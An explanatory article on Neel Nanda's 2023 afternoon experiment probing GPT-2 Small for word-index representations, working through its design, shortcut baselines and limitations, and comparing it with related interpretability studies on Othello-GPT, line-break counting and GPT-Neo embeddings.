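# Neel Nanda's "Tiny Mech Interp Projects" as models for beginner interpretability work

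## What the post was, and what a reader needs to know first

"Tiny Mech Interp Projects: Emergent Positional Embeddings of Words" is a blog post that Neel Nanda published on 18 July 2023. It reports an afternoon of experiments that he did with Wes Gurnee of MIT on GPT-2 Small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. The work is in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network works by examining its weights, which training fixes, and its activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. Nanda wanted to know whether the model keeps track of which word of a sentence it has reached, as well as how many word-pieces it has processed. He wrote the post in a rush as "an exercise in being less of a perfectionist", warned readers to be very skeptical of the results, and described his code as terrible.

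Nanda now runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind. His *About Me* lists a mathematics degree at Cambridge, a year of internships around AI safety, a job at Anthropic under the interpretability researcher Chris Olah, and a period of independent research. He was working independently when he appeared on the podcast AXRP (2023) in February, and the host said he was also producing resources to help build the field. In May, in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) used simple classifiers to find out what information a language model's activations hold. The work done that July afternoon used the same kind of tool, so it was quick partly because both men already knew the method well.

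Nanda had also started his blog to overcome perfectionism, and he wrote its posts as rough first drafts. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast, recounts that Nanda once set out to write a post a day for a month to get over perfectionist paralysis. The July post applied the same approach to research. Near its end, Nanda wrote that he wanted to encourage projects in which someone runs an experiment and publishes quickly, because fast feedback might speed up science as it does programming and start-ups.

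Only one "Tiny Mech Interp Projects" post is known, though the title looks like the name of a series. Nanda's list of his technical posts has one entry with that title, and it is the newest on the list. The twenty latest posts on his LessWrong page in December 2025, which went back to June, include no second one. Neither list covers the time between that entry and June 2025. Around the time of the post, Nanda published other short or unfinished pieces, including a live recording of himself doing research, a write-up of an incomplete Anthropic project on a method called attribution patching, a follow-up on the board-game model Othello-GPT, and puzzles such as *Mech Interp Puzzle 2*.

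The 2023 post also dates from a time when many in the field, including Nanda, hoped to fully reverse-engineer models. He has been more pessimistic about that goal since mid-2024, according to *Neel Nanda*, a profile by MATS, the mentoring programme in which he supervises researchers. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Nanda, Lewis Smith and six co-authors announced that the DeepMind team had turned to problems that bear more directly on safety. Readers today can follow the post's format but choose a different kind of question.

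### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

GPT-2 Small is a transformer, the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models. Given a text, it computes a probability for every possible next token. A token is a word or part of a word, usually including the preceding space. Common words tend to be single tokens, while rarer ones are split into several. In Nanda's example, " Alexander" is one token and " Neel" is two, " Ne" and "el".

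Because some words take more tokens than others, you can't tell which word a token belongs to from its absolute position, which is its place in the prompt counted in tokens. For example, the second word begins at the second token in " Alexander slept" but at the third in " Neel slept".

The model first turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (768 of them in GPT-2 Small). It does so with what amounts to a huge lookup table, and *Mech Interp Puzzle 2* puts the size of the vocabulary at 50,000 tokens, each with its own learned vector. From then on the model keeps one running vector for each token in the prompt, the residual stream. GPT-2 Small has twelve layers, and every layer reads the residual stream and adds something to it. In symbols, if *x* is a token's vector on entering a layer, then on leaving it the vector is

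*x* + *a* + *m*,

where *a* comes from the layer's attention heads and *m* from a small network called an MLP (multi-layer perceptron). After the last layer, the model converts the final token's vector into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities. Much interpretability work comes down to asking what a residual stream vector contains partway through this process.

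The MLP handles each token separately, so only attention moves information from one token to another. Each layer has twelve attention heads, making 144 in the whole model. For each token, a head assigns weights that add up to one across that token and all earlier ones. It then copies a weighted mix of information from those tokens into the current token's residual stream. One set of learned matrices determines where the head attends, and another determines what it copies.

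An attention head computes its weights by comparing vectors, so without position information it can attend to a token twenty places back as easily as to the one just before. For word order to matter, either the vectors or the attention calculation must include information about position. Models usually get this from a positional embedding. *Understanding positional features in layer 0 SAEs* explains that GPT-2 Small learns a vector for each absolute position and adds it to the token's vector at the start. Luo and Love (2025), in *Giving LLMs too much RoPE*, point out that most schemes are instead fixed in advance, on the assumption that nearby words matter more. Gibson (2025), in *Positional embeddings in GPT-2 lie near(ish) the surface of a hypersphere*, notes that modern models no longer add position vectors the way GPT-2 does. Findings about GPT-2's position vectors may therefore not transfer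 to newer models, though those models must still handle words that span different numbers of tokens.

A model can also work out positions it was not given. In *Real-Time Research Recording*, the live recording from November 2022, Nanda trained a toy transformer without positional embeddings to predict the previous token, a task that requires some information about order. A two-layer model learned to derive the positions. Nanda chose this small question because it would make a good demonstration, and he admitted that he would not have published the recording if it had been too much of a mess. Still, the result makes it less surprising that a model given absolute positions might compute others.

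### Reading information and showing that the model uses it

The simplest way to look for such a computed position is a linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's activations to test whether some information can be read from them. The researcher runs the model on many texts, saves the activations at a chosen layer, and labels each one with the property of interest, for example which word of the sentence the token belongs to. For each possible label *c*, the probe computes a score

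*s* = *w* · *x* + *b*,

where *x* is the saved activation vector and *w* and *b* are weights and an offset specific to that label. The probe's guess is the label with the highest score. Training adjusts only the probe's own numbers and leaves the language model alone. The researcher then measures how often the guesses are right on examples held back from training. Gurnee and colleagues used a stricter version that allows the probe to read only *k* neurons, down to a single one, to see how concentrated the information is.

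If a probe predicts a label accurately, the activations contain something correlated with that label. The probe may be detecting a confound, which is another property that varies with the one under test. For example, if every name in the training texts starts with a capital letter, a probe for names may be a probe for capitals. Better data can fix this, but even with perfect data, an accurate probe doesn't show that any later layer uses the property. The property may be a by-product of some other calculation.

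Closing that second gap requires a causal test, in which the researcher changes or removes part of the model's activations to see whether its behaviour changes. In activation patching, a common form of this test, the researcher runs the model on two prompts that differ in one respect, copies some activations from the second run into the first, and lets the model finish. If the answer changes to match the second prompt, those activations carried information the model uses. Probes are much quicker to set up because they need only labels and a standard classifier, so afternoon projects tend to rely on them.

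### Which name came first

The observation behind Nanda's project came from *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), a much longer study that did run causal tests. Wang, Variengien and colleagues studied how GPT-2 Small finishes a line like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right continuation is "Mary", the indirect object. Across 100,000 such sentences, the model gave the correct name a higher probability than the repeated one 99.3% of the time. The logit for the correct name was 3.56 higher on average, a gap that makes "Mary" about 35 times as probable as "John". The task is still used as a test bed. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses it with the same model, partly because a one-token answer is easy to score.

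Wang and colleagues traced most of the behaviour to 26 attention heads. Simplified, the process has three steps:

1. At the second "John", some heads detect that the name has occurred before and record where.
2. At the last token, "to", four other heads pick this record up.
3. A further group of heads, also at "to", attends to the names in the sentence and copies one of them to the output. The record from the previous step steers this group away from "John", which leaves "Mary".

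The researchers found two signals in the record. One marks the repeated name itself ("John") as the name to avoid, and the other marks the position where it first appeared, whatever name stands there. To separate the two signals, they patched in the output that the four heads in step 2 produced on altered sentences. Swapping the order of "Mary" and "John" in the opening clause, for example, reverses the position signal but leaves the name signal unchanged. The average logit differences were as follows, where a negative number means that the model now gives the wrong name the higher logit.

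| Name signal | Position signal unchanged | Position signal reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| From a random name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| Reversed | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Reversing the position signal alone flipped the answer, but reversing the name signal alone did not. The researchers summarised the table by expressing the logit difference as roughly 2.31 times the position signal plus 0.99 times the name signal, where each signal is 1 when unchanged and −1 when reversed, and the name signal is 0 when random. Position therefore had more than twice the effect of the name. This is a causal result, so the model uses some kind of position here.

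The position signal does not seem to depend much on absolute position, even though GPT-2 Small receives that information directly. When the researchers patched in activations from sentences with longer openings, which push every name further along the prompt, the logit difference rose only from 3.56 to 3.57. They suspected that the signal mostly encodes the distance between the two mentions of "John", but wrote that they had no complete answer.

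Nanda's post gives a different interpretation, which he credits to Alexandre Variengien, who co-wrote the study: the heads pass along whether a name came first or second in the sentence. (Nanda refers to the indirect object's place and the study to the repeated name's, but with only two names, either one determines the other.) The tests with longer openings can't distinguish order from distance, because the researchers kept the distance between the two mentions constant. Variengien noted that the signal also survives patching between sentence templates in which the names are at different absolute positions.

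Some pairs of templates would distinguish the two readings. The two mentions of "John" are eight tokens apart in both "After John and Mary went to the store, John" and "When Mary and John got a drink at the store, John", but John is the first name in the first sentence and the second name in the other. A signal that held only the distance would be identical in both sentences, so the model could not use it to determine which name to avoid. However, Nanda reports the point without figures, and there is some support for the distance reading, since Gibson describes a mechanism that GPT-2 appears to use to measure the distance between duplicate tokens. The order reading was worth testing but not yet established.

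Nanda also had general reasons to find it plausible. A model will often need to attend to the previous word, or to the matching word in the previous sentence, and these targets are easier to specify in terms of words than tokens. Order also takes few bits to represent. "First or second" takes one bit, whereas picking out one of the 100 first names in the study's sentences takes between six and seven. He argued that if models do keep such positions, much of what attention heads do may be passing them around, and researchers who expect only absolute positions would misread it.

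Nanda gave the name "emergent positional embedding" to the hypothesis that a language model computes a token's position in natural units, such as "third word" or "second name", and represents it in its activations instead of relying only on the token count.

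## The word-position experiment, step by step

In *Tiny Mech Interp Projects*, Nanda wanted the "dumbest experiment" that could provide evidence on whether such positions exist. He tested words rather than names. The probe had to predict each word's index, counting from zero.

### The design

Every prompt opened with the same sentence about the first public reading of the US Declaration of Independence, followed by a line break and the word "When", about 19 tokens in all. The sentence was filler, added because the earliest positions in a prompt often behave oddly, and the line break served as a reset. "When" is a single capitalised token with no space in front, so every later word could be lowercase with a leading space.

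Seven random words followed, such as "tokenizer help apple dramatisation architecture sick alpaca". For each word, Nanda picked a length of one, two or three tokens with equal probability, then picked a word of that length from a dictionary of common English words. He didn't check whether the words made sense together or repeated.

He ran GPT-2 Small on these prompts and saved the residual stream after layer 3, which is the fourth of twelve layers because numbering starts at zero. The probe was a logistic regression, a standard linear classifier, from the scikit-learn library with default settings. He trained it on 10,000 examples and validated it on 17,920, one for each of the seven words in 2,560 prompts. The training words came from 80% of the dictionary and the validation words from the other 20%, so the probe could not succeed by memorising particular words.

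The probe read only the last token of each word. The leading space in a word's first token shows that a new word has begun, but at the last token nothing yet indicates whether the word is over. Nanda guessed that this made the task harder and success more impressive, but he did not check.

### Reading the plot

The post shows the result in one plot with seven rows, one for each true word index. The horizontal axis is absolute position. Each bar covers the words with a given index that end at a given position, and its colours show how often the probe guessed each of the seven labels for those words. A perfect probe would produce a single colour in each row.

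The informative comparison is between bars at the same absolute position. Later words tend to end at later positions, so a probe that used only position would often predict the right index. But it could not distinguish a second word from a third when both end at the same position, so their bars would look alike.

Nanda uses position 22 as his example, which is the fourth token after the opening text. A second word ends there if the first two words have lengths 3 and 1, and a third word ends there if the first three have lengths 1, 2 and 1. For second words, the bar is mostly the correct index 1, with a few guesses of 0 and 2. For third words, it is mostly the correct index 2. (The post gives the second bar's position as 23. This is apparently a slip, because that bar is the second in its row, the row starts at position 21, and Nanda describes the two positions as the same.)

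Given the experiment's design, about 850 second words and 280 third words in the validation set should end at position 22, so this comparison uses hundreds of cases. The bars at the ends of the rows are much less reliable. For example, a seventh word ends at position 25 only if all seven words are single tokens, which should happen about once in 2,560 prompts.

The probe distinguished early words clearly at every position. It did much worse on later words, though still visibly better than chance. Nanda forgot to record the overall accuracy, and he had banned himself from running code while writing the post, so readers have to judge the result by eye.

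### What the shortcuts are worth

Nanda acknowledged that he had not balanced absolute position between the labels, and Baldwin and Newkirk point out the same correlation between position and label in a later replication, *Probing for Emergent Relative Word Representation in GPT-2*. Nanda did not calculate how accurate a probe could be using position alone, but his design determines the answer. The figures below are not from his post but come from counting the equally likely combinations of word lengths.

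Let *S*ₖ be the total number of tokens in the first *k* words. An ideal guesser who sees only that a word ends *s* tokens after the opening text will choose the *k* for which *S*ₖ = *s* is most probable. At *s* = 4, for instance, the probability is 1/3 for the second word, 1/9 for the third and 1/81 for the fourth, so the best guess is always the second. Since all seven words are equally common in the data, the guesser's overall accuracy is

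(1/7) × Σₛ maxₖ P(*S*ₖ = *s*),

where the sum runs over all possible values of *s*, from 1 to 21. The sum comes to 3.82, and the accuracy to 55%. Random guessing would get 14%.

| Word | Positions where it can end | Correct guesses from position alone |
|---|---|---|
| First | 19–21 | 100% |
| Second | 20–24 | 56% |
| Third | 21–27 | 48% |
| Fourth | 22–30 | 43% |
| Fifth | 23–33 | 40% |
| Sixth | 24–36 | 37% |
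| Seventh | 25–39 | 59% |

(At position 23 the second and third words are equally likely, and the table assumes that the guesser picks the second.)

This guesser is also best on the first word and gets steadily worse up to the sixth, so the decline on later words is not by itself evidence that the model counts words. The seventh word is easier only because there is no eighth to confuse it with.

The leading space provides a second shortcut. If the last token of a word begins with a space, the word has only one token. For a given position, a one-token last word makes it more likely that more words came before it. An ideal guesser who sees both the position and whether the last token begins with a space gets 61% right.

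Nanda lists this cue among his limitations, and it arises because he probes last tokens. Probing first tokens would remove the cue, since every word here starts with a space. But guessing from position alone would then score 64%, because the first word always starts in the same place. So he was right that the last token is slightly harder, at least for someone relying on these shortcuts.

An accuracy of 60% would have been almost no evidence of word counting, even though it is more than four times chance. An accuracy well above 61% would have ruled out these two cues as the whole explanation, but other cues would remain. For example, in these prompts, the number of tokens since the line break that have a leading space gives the word index exactly.

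A figure below 61% would have been ambiguous too, because a real probe may not use the shortcuts perfectly. *Understanding positional features in layer 0 SAEs* reports that GPT-2 Small's vectors for adjacent positions are very similar, so a probe may confuse them. The few guesses of index 0 at position 22 fit this explanation. First words have at most three tokens, so none can end there, and a probe that read the position exactly would never make that mistake.

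The plot is therefore better evidence than the missing number would be. Based on position alone, the best guess is that every word ending at position 22 is a second word. Adding the space cue would not change that guess, because among words whose final token is at that position and has a leading space, second words still outnumber third words by nine to six. Yet the probe labelled most of the third words correctly.

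The probe could still be using the cues badly, by guessing "third" whenever it detects a leading space. It would then label two-thirds of the third words at this position correctly and mislabel one-third of the second words. The post describes the errors on second words as small, which counts against this explanation, but gives no percentages.

### The other limitations

Nanda chose layer 3 arbitrarily and didn't look at any others. He also used the same opening text throughout, so absolute position and the number of tokens since the line break always rose together. Varying the length of the opening would separate those two, but it wouldn't show that the model counts words, because the model could still be tracking tokens since the line break.

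He also ran no causal test, so the probe's success doesn't show whether later layers use the word index. He suggested an explanation in which they don't. One direction in the residual stream might mark tokens that begin with a space, and some attention heads might, for unrelated reasons, attend strongly to the last full stop and slightly to every token since. The space signal in those heads' output would then grow with the number of words, and a probe could read the count from it even if later layers never used it.

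Nanda objected that this would explain correct guesses only for index 0 and index 6, not for the middle words. That seems too strong, because a probe with a separate weight and offset for each label can divide a single quantity into seven ordered ranges. For example, if *x* is the strength of the signal and the score for label *c* is *cx* − *c*²/2, then at *x* = 3 the scores for labels 2, 3 and 4 are 4, 4.5 and 4, so the probe picks label 3. The explanation is therefore still possible as long as the signal grows steadily enough.

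To test whether the model uses what the probe found, he proposed looking for attention heads that follow word structure, such as heads that attend to the first or last token of the previous word. A researcher could then remove the probe's directions from the activations and see whether those heads attend elsewhere.

Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, ran both kinds of check on a related question. They gave models such as Llama2-7B lists of objects in labelled boxes, such as coffee in Box Z, then a stone in Box M, then a map in Box H. They found a direction in the activations that tracks whether a box came first, second or third. To separate order from position, they added filler phrases of different lengths to the start of the prompt, which moved every box to a later position without changing the order. The direction still correlated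 strongly with order and hardly at all with position. When they shifted the activation for Box Z along this direction, the model's answer about the box's contents changed from the coffee to the stone, and with a larger shift to the map. This is much stronger evidence than a probe alone, although it concerns the order of items in a list rather than the word index.

### Holding the shortcuts fixed

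Nanda's next steps included a dataset balanced for absolute position, for example one for training the probe to distinguish third words from fourth words at position 25. Third and fourth words are almost equally common there (18 to 16), so position would help the probe little. But the probe could still use the space cue. Guessing "fourth" for last tokens with a leading space and "third" for the rest would be right about 65% of the time.

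He also proposed a tighter comparison, between word lengths of 3|1 and 1|2|1:

| Word lengths | First token | Second token | Third token | Fourth token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3\|1 | Space, word 1 | No space, word 1 | No space, word 1 | Space, word 2 |
| 1\|2\|1 | Space, word 1 | Space, word 2 | No space, word 2 | Space, word 3 |

The fourth token belongs to the second word in one case and the third word in the other. It has the same position and a leading space in both cases, so neither shortcut helps. The token before it has no leading space in either case. The two patterns differ only in whether the second token begins a new word.

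Nanda intended this pair for activation patching, measuring the difference between the probe's scores for "second word" and "third word". This would help locate the parts of the model that compute the information the probe detects, but it would not show that the model uses that information, because the measurement does not take into account the model's own predictions.

The comparison also can't separate a count of words from a count of leading spaces, since the two rise together in both prompts. To separate them, he suggested using random tokens that don't form words, some with leading spaces and some without. If the results looked the same, "word index" would be the wrong name for what the probe found.

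### The conjectured circuit

The part of the follow-up that most interested Nanda was finding the circuit that computes the index. He had no evidence about it yet, but he offered a specific guess:

1. Each token's initial vector includes a direction that marks whether the token begins with a space.
2. Certain attention heads give a high score to the line break or full stop at the start of the sentence, a low score to each token with a leading space, and a score of minus infinity to everything else.
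3. These heads copy only the space signal, and nothing from the line break, so their output grows stronger with each new word.
4. An MLP layer converts the different strengths into a separate direction for each word index.

The line break or full stop acts as an anchor, and each new word takes some attention away from it. Without the anchor, the attention weights on the word tokens would always add up to one, and the output would be the same after two words as after six.

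Attention weights are proportional to the exponentials of the scores. With Nanda's example scores of 3 for the anchor and 1 for each token that begins with a space, the share of attention on these space-initial tokens is *n* / (*e*² + *n*) after *n* words. The share is 12% after one word, 21% after two and 29% after three, but the seventh word raises it only from 45% to 49%. By the ninety-eighth word, the increase is less than a tenth of a percentage point.

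This would explain why the probe did worse on later words. It also led him to predict that models represent positions such as "the third word in the fifth sentence" rather than anything like "word 98". But the overlap in positions also makes later words harder, as the shortcut calculation shows. A dataset balanced for position, and preferably for the space cue too, would help separate the two explanations.

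*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) describes a counting mechanism with a similar anchor, though it counts characters rather than words. (Wes Gurnee was also Nanda's partner in the 2023 experiment.) Anthropic's model Claude 3.5 Haiku uses this mechanism to decide where to break lines in text of fixed width. Several heads in the first layer attend to the previous line break for a certain number of tokens, then spread their attention over later tokens. Their combined output estimates how many characters the line contains so far, with a correction for tokens that are longer or shorter than average. Replacing the part of the activations that encodes this count changed the model's prediction about whether to break the line.

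The mechanism matches Nanda's guess about the anchor, but not his guess that an MLP layer later does the conversion. Attention heads contributed about four times as much to the character count as the MLPs did, and it took several heads with different ranges to make the count precise. The team first tried to work out the mechanism with probes and patching alone, but made little progress because they were probing for quantities the model does not represent cleanly. A model might not represent the word index cleanly either.

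### What a careful reader can believe

The write-up is honest mainly because Nanda gave readers what they need to argue against him. He named both shortcuts and described one way the probe could succeed without the model using the information. He also published his code and an appendix that specifies how he chose the word lengths. Anyone can use that appendix to calculate how much the shortcuts help the probe, though he didn't. His claim that "the model tracks this feature" is stronger than the limitations he described allow, if tracking means more than holding information that a probe can read.

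The position 22 comparison is still good evidence that GPT-2 Small's activations after layer 3 contain information about word index beyond what absolute position provides, at least for the first few words of these artificial sequences. The experiment did not establish whether the model counts words or leading spaces, or whether it uses the count for anything.

Larger models now provide better evidence for the broader idea that models represent positions in units other than tokens. In *The Geometry of Contextual Relations*, Zhou (2026) asked models questions about short lists of facts and calculated how the activations change when the question is about, for example, the second fact instead of the first. Adding that change to the activations for a new list made Qwen2.5-7B answer with the intended fact in 84% of cases, compared with at most 0.01% for random changes of the same size. The success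 rates were 54% for a Gemma model and 36% for a Llama model.

How much a model relies on order also depends on its design. *Shifting Mechanisms* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2026) tested 22 models and found that those with the same position scheme in every layer retrieved items from a list mainly by their place in it. Models that vary the scheme between layers, as a growing number of recent ones do, relied more on the items' content.

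## What came of this and other short projects

Julian Baldwin and Ryan Newkirk, students at Northwestern University, repeated Nanda's experiment for a class in 2024. They used ten random words per prompt instead of seven, taken from a list of the 10,000 most common English words. They labelled every token with its word's index, whereas Nanda had used only the last token of each word, and trained a linear probe at each of GPT-2 Small's twelve layers.

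Accuracy peaked at layers 3 and 4, so Nanda's arbitrary choice of layer 3 was a good one. The layer 3 probe labelled 75% of tokens correctly, against 10% for random guessing. The students also reported an F1 score for each word. F1 combines precision (*P*), the share of the probe's uses of a label that are correct, with recall (*R*), the share of tokens with that label that the probe labels correctly. It equals 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*), and a perfect score is 1.

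| Word | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th | 7th | 8th | 9th | 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.77 |

The probe predicted "sixth" and "eighth" too often and "seventh" and "ninth" too rarely, which suggests it could locate late words only roughly. As with Nanda's seven words, a probe that used only absolute position would produce the same general shape, a decline followed by a rebound at the end.

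The students did not report how many tokens the words take, which determines how much of the 75% could come from such shortcuts. Common words are mostly single tokens, and if every word were a single token, position alone would give the word index exactly. The table below shows the best possible accuracy for two assumed mixes of one-token and two-token words.

| Share of words with two tokens | Position alone | Position and leading space |
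|---|---|---|
| One in four | 54% | 60% |
| One in ten | 66% | 71% |

If one word in twenty were two tokens long, a probe using just the two cues would score above 80%. The replication therefore confirms that a probe can predict word index well, but its headline accuracy is no stronger evidence of word counting than Nanda's plot was.

Baldwin and Newkirk then moved to real sentences from the Brown corpus of English texts and from presidential speeches. Some sentences ran to more than 100 words, so the students sorted word positions into equally filled bins and trained the probe to predict the bin. With ten bins, the probe was right 63% of the time on the Brown corpus and 45% on the speeches. A probe on GPT-2 Medium, a larger model, did no better on the Brown corpus and reached 49% on the speeches.

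For comparison, they trained the same probe on a randomly initialised model, and it scored about 10%, no better than chance. This shows that the probe can't learn the labels from noise, but it doesn't rule out the absolute-position shortcut, because GPT-2 gets its orderly position vectors from training. A probe that reads those vectors would beat the untrained baseline even if the model didn't count words.

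One of their illustrations is better evidence on this point. In a passage of several sentences, the probe's signal for "start of sentence" rose at the beginning of each sentence, although later sentences begin at much higher absolute positions. The full stops in "George R. R. Martin" did not set it off, so it was not simply responding to full stops. Absolute position alone can't explain this pattern, but a signal that marks new sentences without counting words could. The students left causal tests to future work.

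### A full study of a similar question

Anthropic's October 2025 study of line breaks includes the causal tests that both word-position projects lacked. Wes Gurnee led the study, but its reference list does not include the 2023 post, so there is no basis for saying it built on that post. Gurnee and colleagues do make a similar general point, that earlier work had concentrated on token positions and that other units may be more useful to models.

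They also cite a 2024 note by Bilal Chughtai and Yeu-Tong Lau, from a few days' work in the training phase of Nanda's MATS group. Chughtai and Lau used a sparse autoencoder, which splits activations into many separate features, and found about 50 features for absolute position in GPT-2 Small. Most of these features cover a range of positions.

The line-break team started from a model behavior they could measure. They wrapped ordinary prose at fixed widths from 15 to 150 characters, and Claude 3.5 Haiku reliably predicted the breaks by the third line. Nanda's random words did not provide a behavior to measure, because no prediction the model makes about "sick alpaca" obviously depends on those being the sixth and seventh words.

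A linear probe on the activations after layer 1 predicted the number of characters in the line so far with an *R*² of 0.985. When Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages lay along a twisting curve, and it took six dimensions to capture 95% of their variation. The team explains that a curve can keep 150 values far enough apart to distinguish neighbours using vectors of similar length, whereas a straight line would need some of the vectors to be very long. An afternoon project that stopped at the probe could have concluded that the model stores the count along one direction.

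They ran two causal tests on this part of the activations:

1. They removed it and compared the damage with that from removing a random part of the same size. Predictions got much worse only where the next token was a line break.
2. They took a prompt whose last line had 42 characters and substituted another count. If *μ*₄₂ is the average activation at 42 characters and *μ*ₖ the average at *k* characters, the edited activation is *x* − *μ*₄₂ + *μ*ₖ. Making this change in just the six dimensions was enough to alter whether the model broke the line.

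The word-position work needed something close to the second test. A comparable experiment would replace the average activation for "second word" with the one for "third word", then check whether a behaviour that should depend on word position changes.

The team then traced how the model uses the count. Some attention heads compare it with the width of earlier lines to estimate the space left, and later layers combine that estimate with the length of the likely next word. Heads that normally attend to the previous line break sometimes attend instead to "@@", a marker in listings of code changes. This account led the team to predict correctly that inserting "@@" into ordinary prose, without changing the line's length, would disrupt the model's prediction of a line break. No probe would have suggested this. Of 180 two-character strings the team tried, most had only a moderate effect, and the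 few that severely disrupted the prediction mostly looked like code.

Even this study left parts unexplained, including how the model combines the widths of several earlier lines. The results of removal tests can also depend on what the researcher removes. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026), removing a fitted helix from the character count at layer 5 had little effect on narrower lines but increased errors as lines got wider.

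GPT-2 would have been a poor choice for this work. T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026) tested several families of open models on text wrapped at 150 characters. The GPT-2 models predicted only 12% to 20% of line breaks, while Pythia-410m, which is smaller than the largest GPT-2, predicted 64%. The same tests show that a probe's accuracy can be a poor guide to a model's behaviour. Probes read the character position slightly better from Pythia-160m than from Pythia-410m (*R*² of 0.74 against 0.72), yet Pythia-160m predicted only 36% of the breaks.

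### A weekend on Othello-GPT

Before he tried the word-position experiment, Nanda had taken another short project as far as a causal test. He published it in March 2023 as *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*. The main results took about 20 hours over two and a half days, and the write-up took much longer.

Othello-GPT is a small transformer that Kenneth Li and colleagues trained on move lists from randomly played games of Othello. It learned to predict legal moves without receiving the board as input. Li's team could reconstruct the board from its activations with an error rate of 1.7% when they used a small neural network as the probe, compared with 20.4% for linear probes. This gap worried Nanda because many interpretability methods assume that models store information in a form that a linear probe can read.

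He started with a very narrow question about one game. He changed its last move, which made a certain square illegal to play, and used activation patching to find which parts of the model responded to the change. Patching a single neuron recovered 75% of the effect. In the positions that activated it most, the neuron responded to a pattern of black and white discs on some moves and to the same pattern with the colours swapped on others. He guessed that the model represents each disc as belonging to the player about to move or to the opponent, "mine" or "theirs", rather than as black or white.

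This explains why the earlier linear probes failed. Let *m* be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let *p* be 1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. The disc is black when *mp* = 1 and white when *mp* = −1. A linear probe can only add multiples of *m* and *p*, and no such sum reproduces their product. If all four combinations are equally common, knowing only *m* or only *p* doesn't help predict *mp*. But if the probe is given only black's turns, *p* is always 1, so *mp* equals *m*, which a linear probe can read.

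Nanda had never trained a probe before. He guessed the settings, trained separate linear probes on odd and even moves, and got nearly perfect accuracy. For a causal test, he took the activations after layer 4 and reversed their component along the probe's direction for one square. The model then predicted moves that were legal on the altered board. He called the causal test the weakest part of his investigation because he had looked only at individual examples and the edits needed some tuning.

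The systematic test came in September, when Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) published *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. They edited the model's activations in 1,000 test positions and counted how many of its top predictions were wrong for the altered board. The model averaged 2.72 errors without an edit and 0.10 with one. Li's more complicated method gave 0.12.

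They also compared the probes with several baselines:

| What the probe or guess uses | Accuracy on the board state |
|---|---|
| Linear probe on an untrained network | 34–37% |
| Most common state of each square at each move | 62% |
| Linear probe for black, white or empty | up to 75% |
| Linear probe for mine, yours or empty | up to 99.6% |

The 75% is less impressive than it looks. Just under half the squares are empty on average over a full game, so a probe that recognised empty squares and guessed every colour at random would score about 73%. The first two rows show that an untrained network is a weak baseline here, because a guess based only on the square and the move number does far better. This also matters for the word-position replication, because Baldwin and Newkirk did not report the equivalent baseline of guessing the most common word index at each token position.

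Nanda and colleagues also found limits to the result. In the second half of the game, the model often computed the legal moves in an earlier layer than it computed the full board. They suggested that it may then use simpler rules alongside the board representation.

Before the word-position project, Baldwin had worked on the same model in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations* (2024), which did control for a confound. Baldwin trained a new version on games in which each sequence favoured one corner of the board, with the move nearest that corner chosen 80% of the time. A probe identified the favoured corner with 99% accuracy. But discs pile up in that corner, so it can be inferred from the board state. To measure this effect, Baldwin fitted the same kind of probe to a model trained only on unbiased games, and the probe reached 93%.

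The remaining gap of six percentage points was possible evidence that the new model represented the preference separately. The causal test then showed that a probe can be right 99% of the time about a property that the researcher can't control. Baldwin could sometimes change the model's favourite move but never fully reversed its preference, and stronger edits made its output incoherent. Edits to individual squares, by contrast, worked almost perfectly in some examples.

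Other researchers have continued the work. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that linear edits to the model's representation of the board changed the predicted moves most clearly around the middle of the model. *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics* (jylin04, 2024), another project from Nanda's MATS training programme, found evidence that the model computes the board from many separate rules, each covering a small area. Short projects are still possible. *othello gpt 0* (2025) replicated the probes on a six-by-six board with more than 98% accuracy, and *othello gpt 1* (2025) added 16 hours of new work over two days.

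Looking back on his weekend, Nanda thought the most important change was suppressing his perfectionism and acting on guesses. He tried the probe before confirming his hypothesis on more neurons, partly because he was late for work. He had first thought of running thousands of games, but found that 50 to 100 were enough for exploring neurons. Playing Othello for the first time also helped, though he spent longer on it than he needed to. He spent about four hours on plots that could have been simpler.

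Nanda was unsure whether beginners should copy this speed. Experience had helped him judge which checks he could skip, and he thought he had been lucky with the project. The problem also suited fast work because the rules of Othello determine the correct board and the legal moves exactly, and Li's team had already released a trained model, data and code. A beginner who picks a question about ordinary language will have to create much of that first.

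### An hour on GPT-Neo

Some of Nanda's exercises were even smaller. In July 2023 he published *Mech Interp Puzzle 1*, which he had first given to his MATS scholars and which he thought had taken them perhaps an hour. It is about the vectors that GPT-Neo, a language model with 125 million parameters, assigns to tokens before its first layer acts on them.

Nanda took 5,000 random tokens and calculated the cosine similarity of every pair of their vectors, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The average was above 0.9, as if nearly all tokens meant the same thing. In GPT-2 Small it was about 0.3.

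The explanation is that every GPT-Neo vector contains the same large offset. Write two token vectors as *c* + *a* and *c* + *b*, where *c* is the offset and *a* and *b* are the parts specific to each token. Suppose *c* has length 3, *a* and *b* have length 1, and all three are at right angles, which is roughly true of unrelated directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions. The dot product is then 3² = 9, because all the other terms are zero. Each vector has length √(3² + 1²) = √10, so the cosine similarity is

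9 / (√10 × √10) = 0.9.

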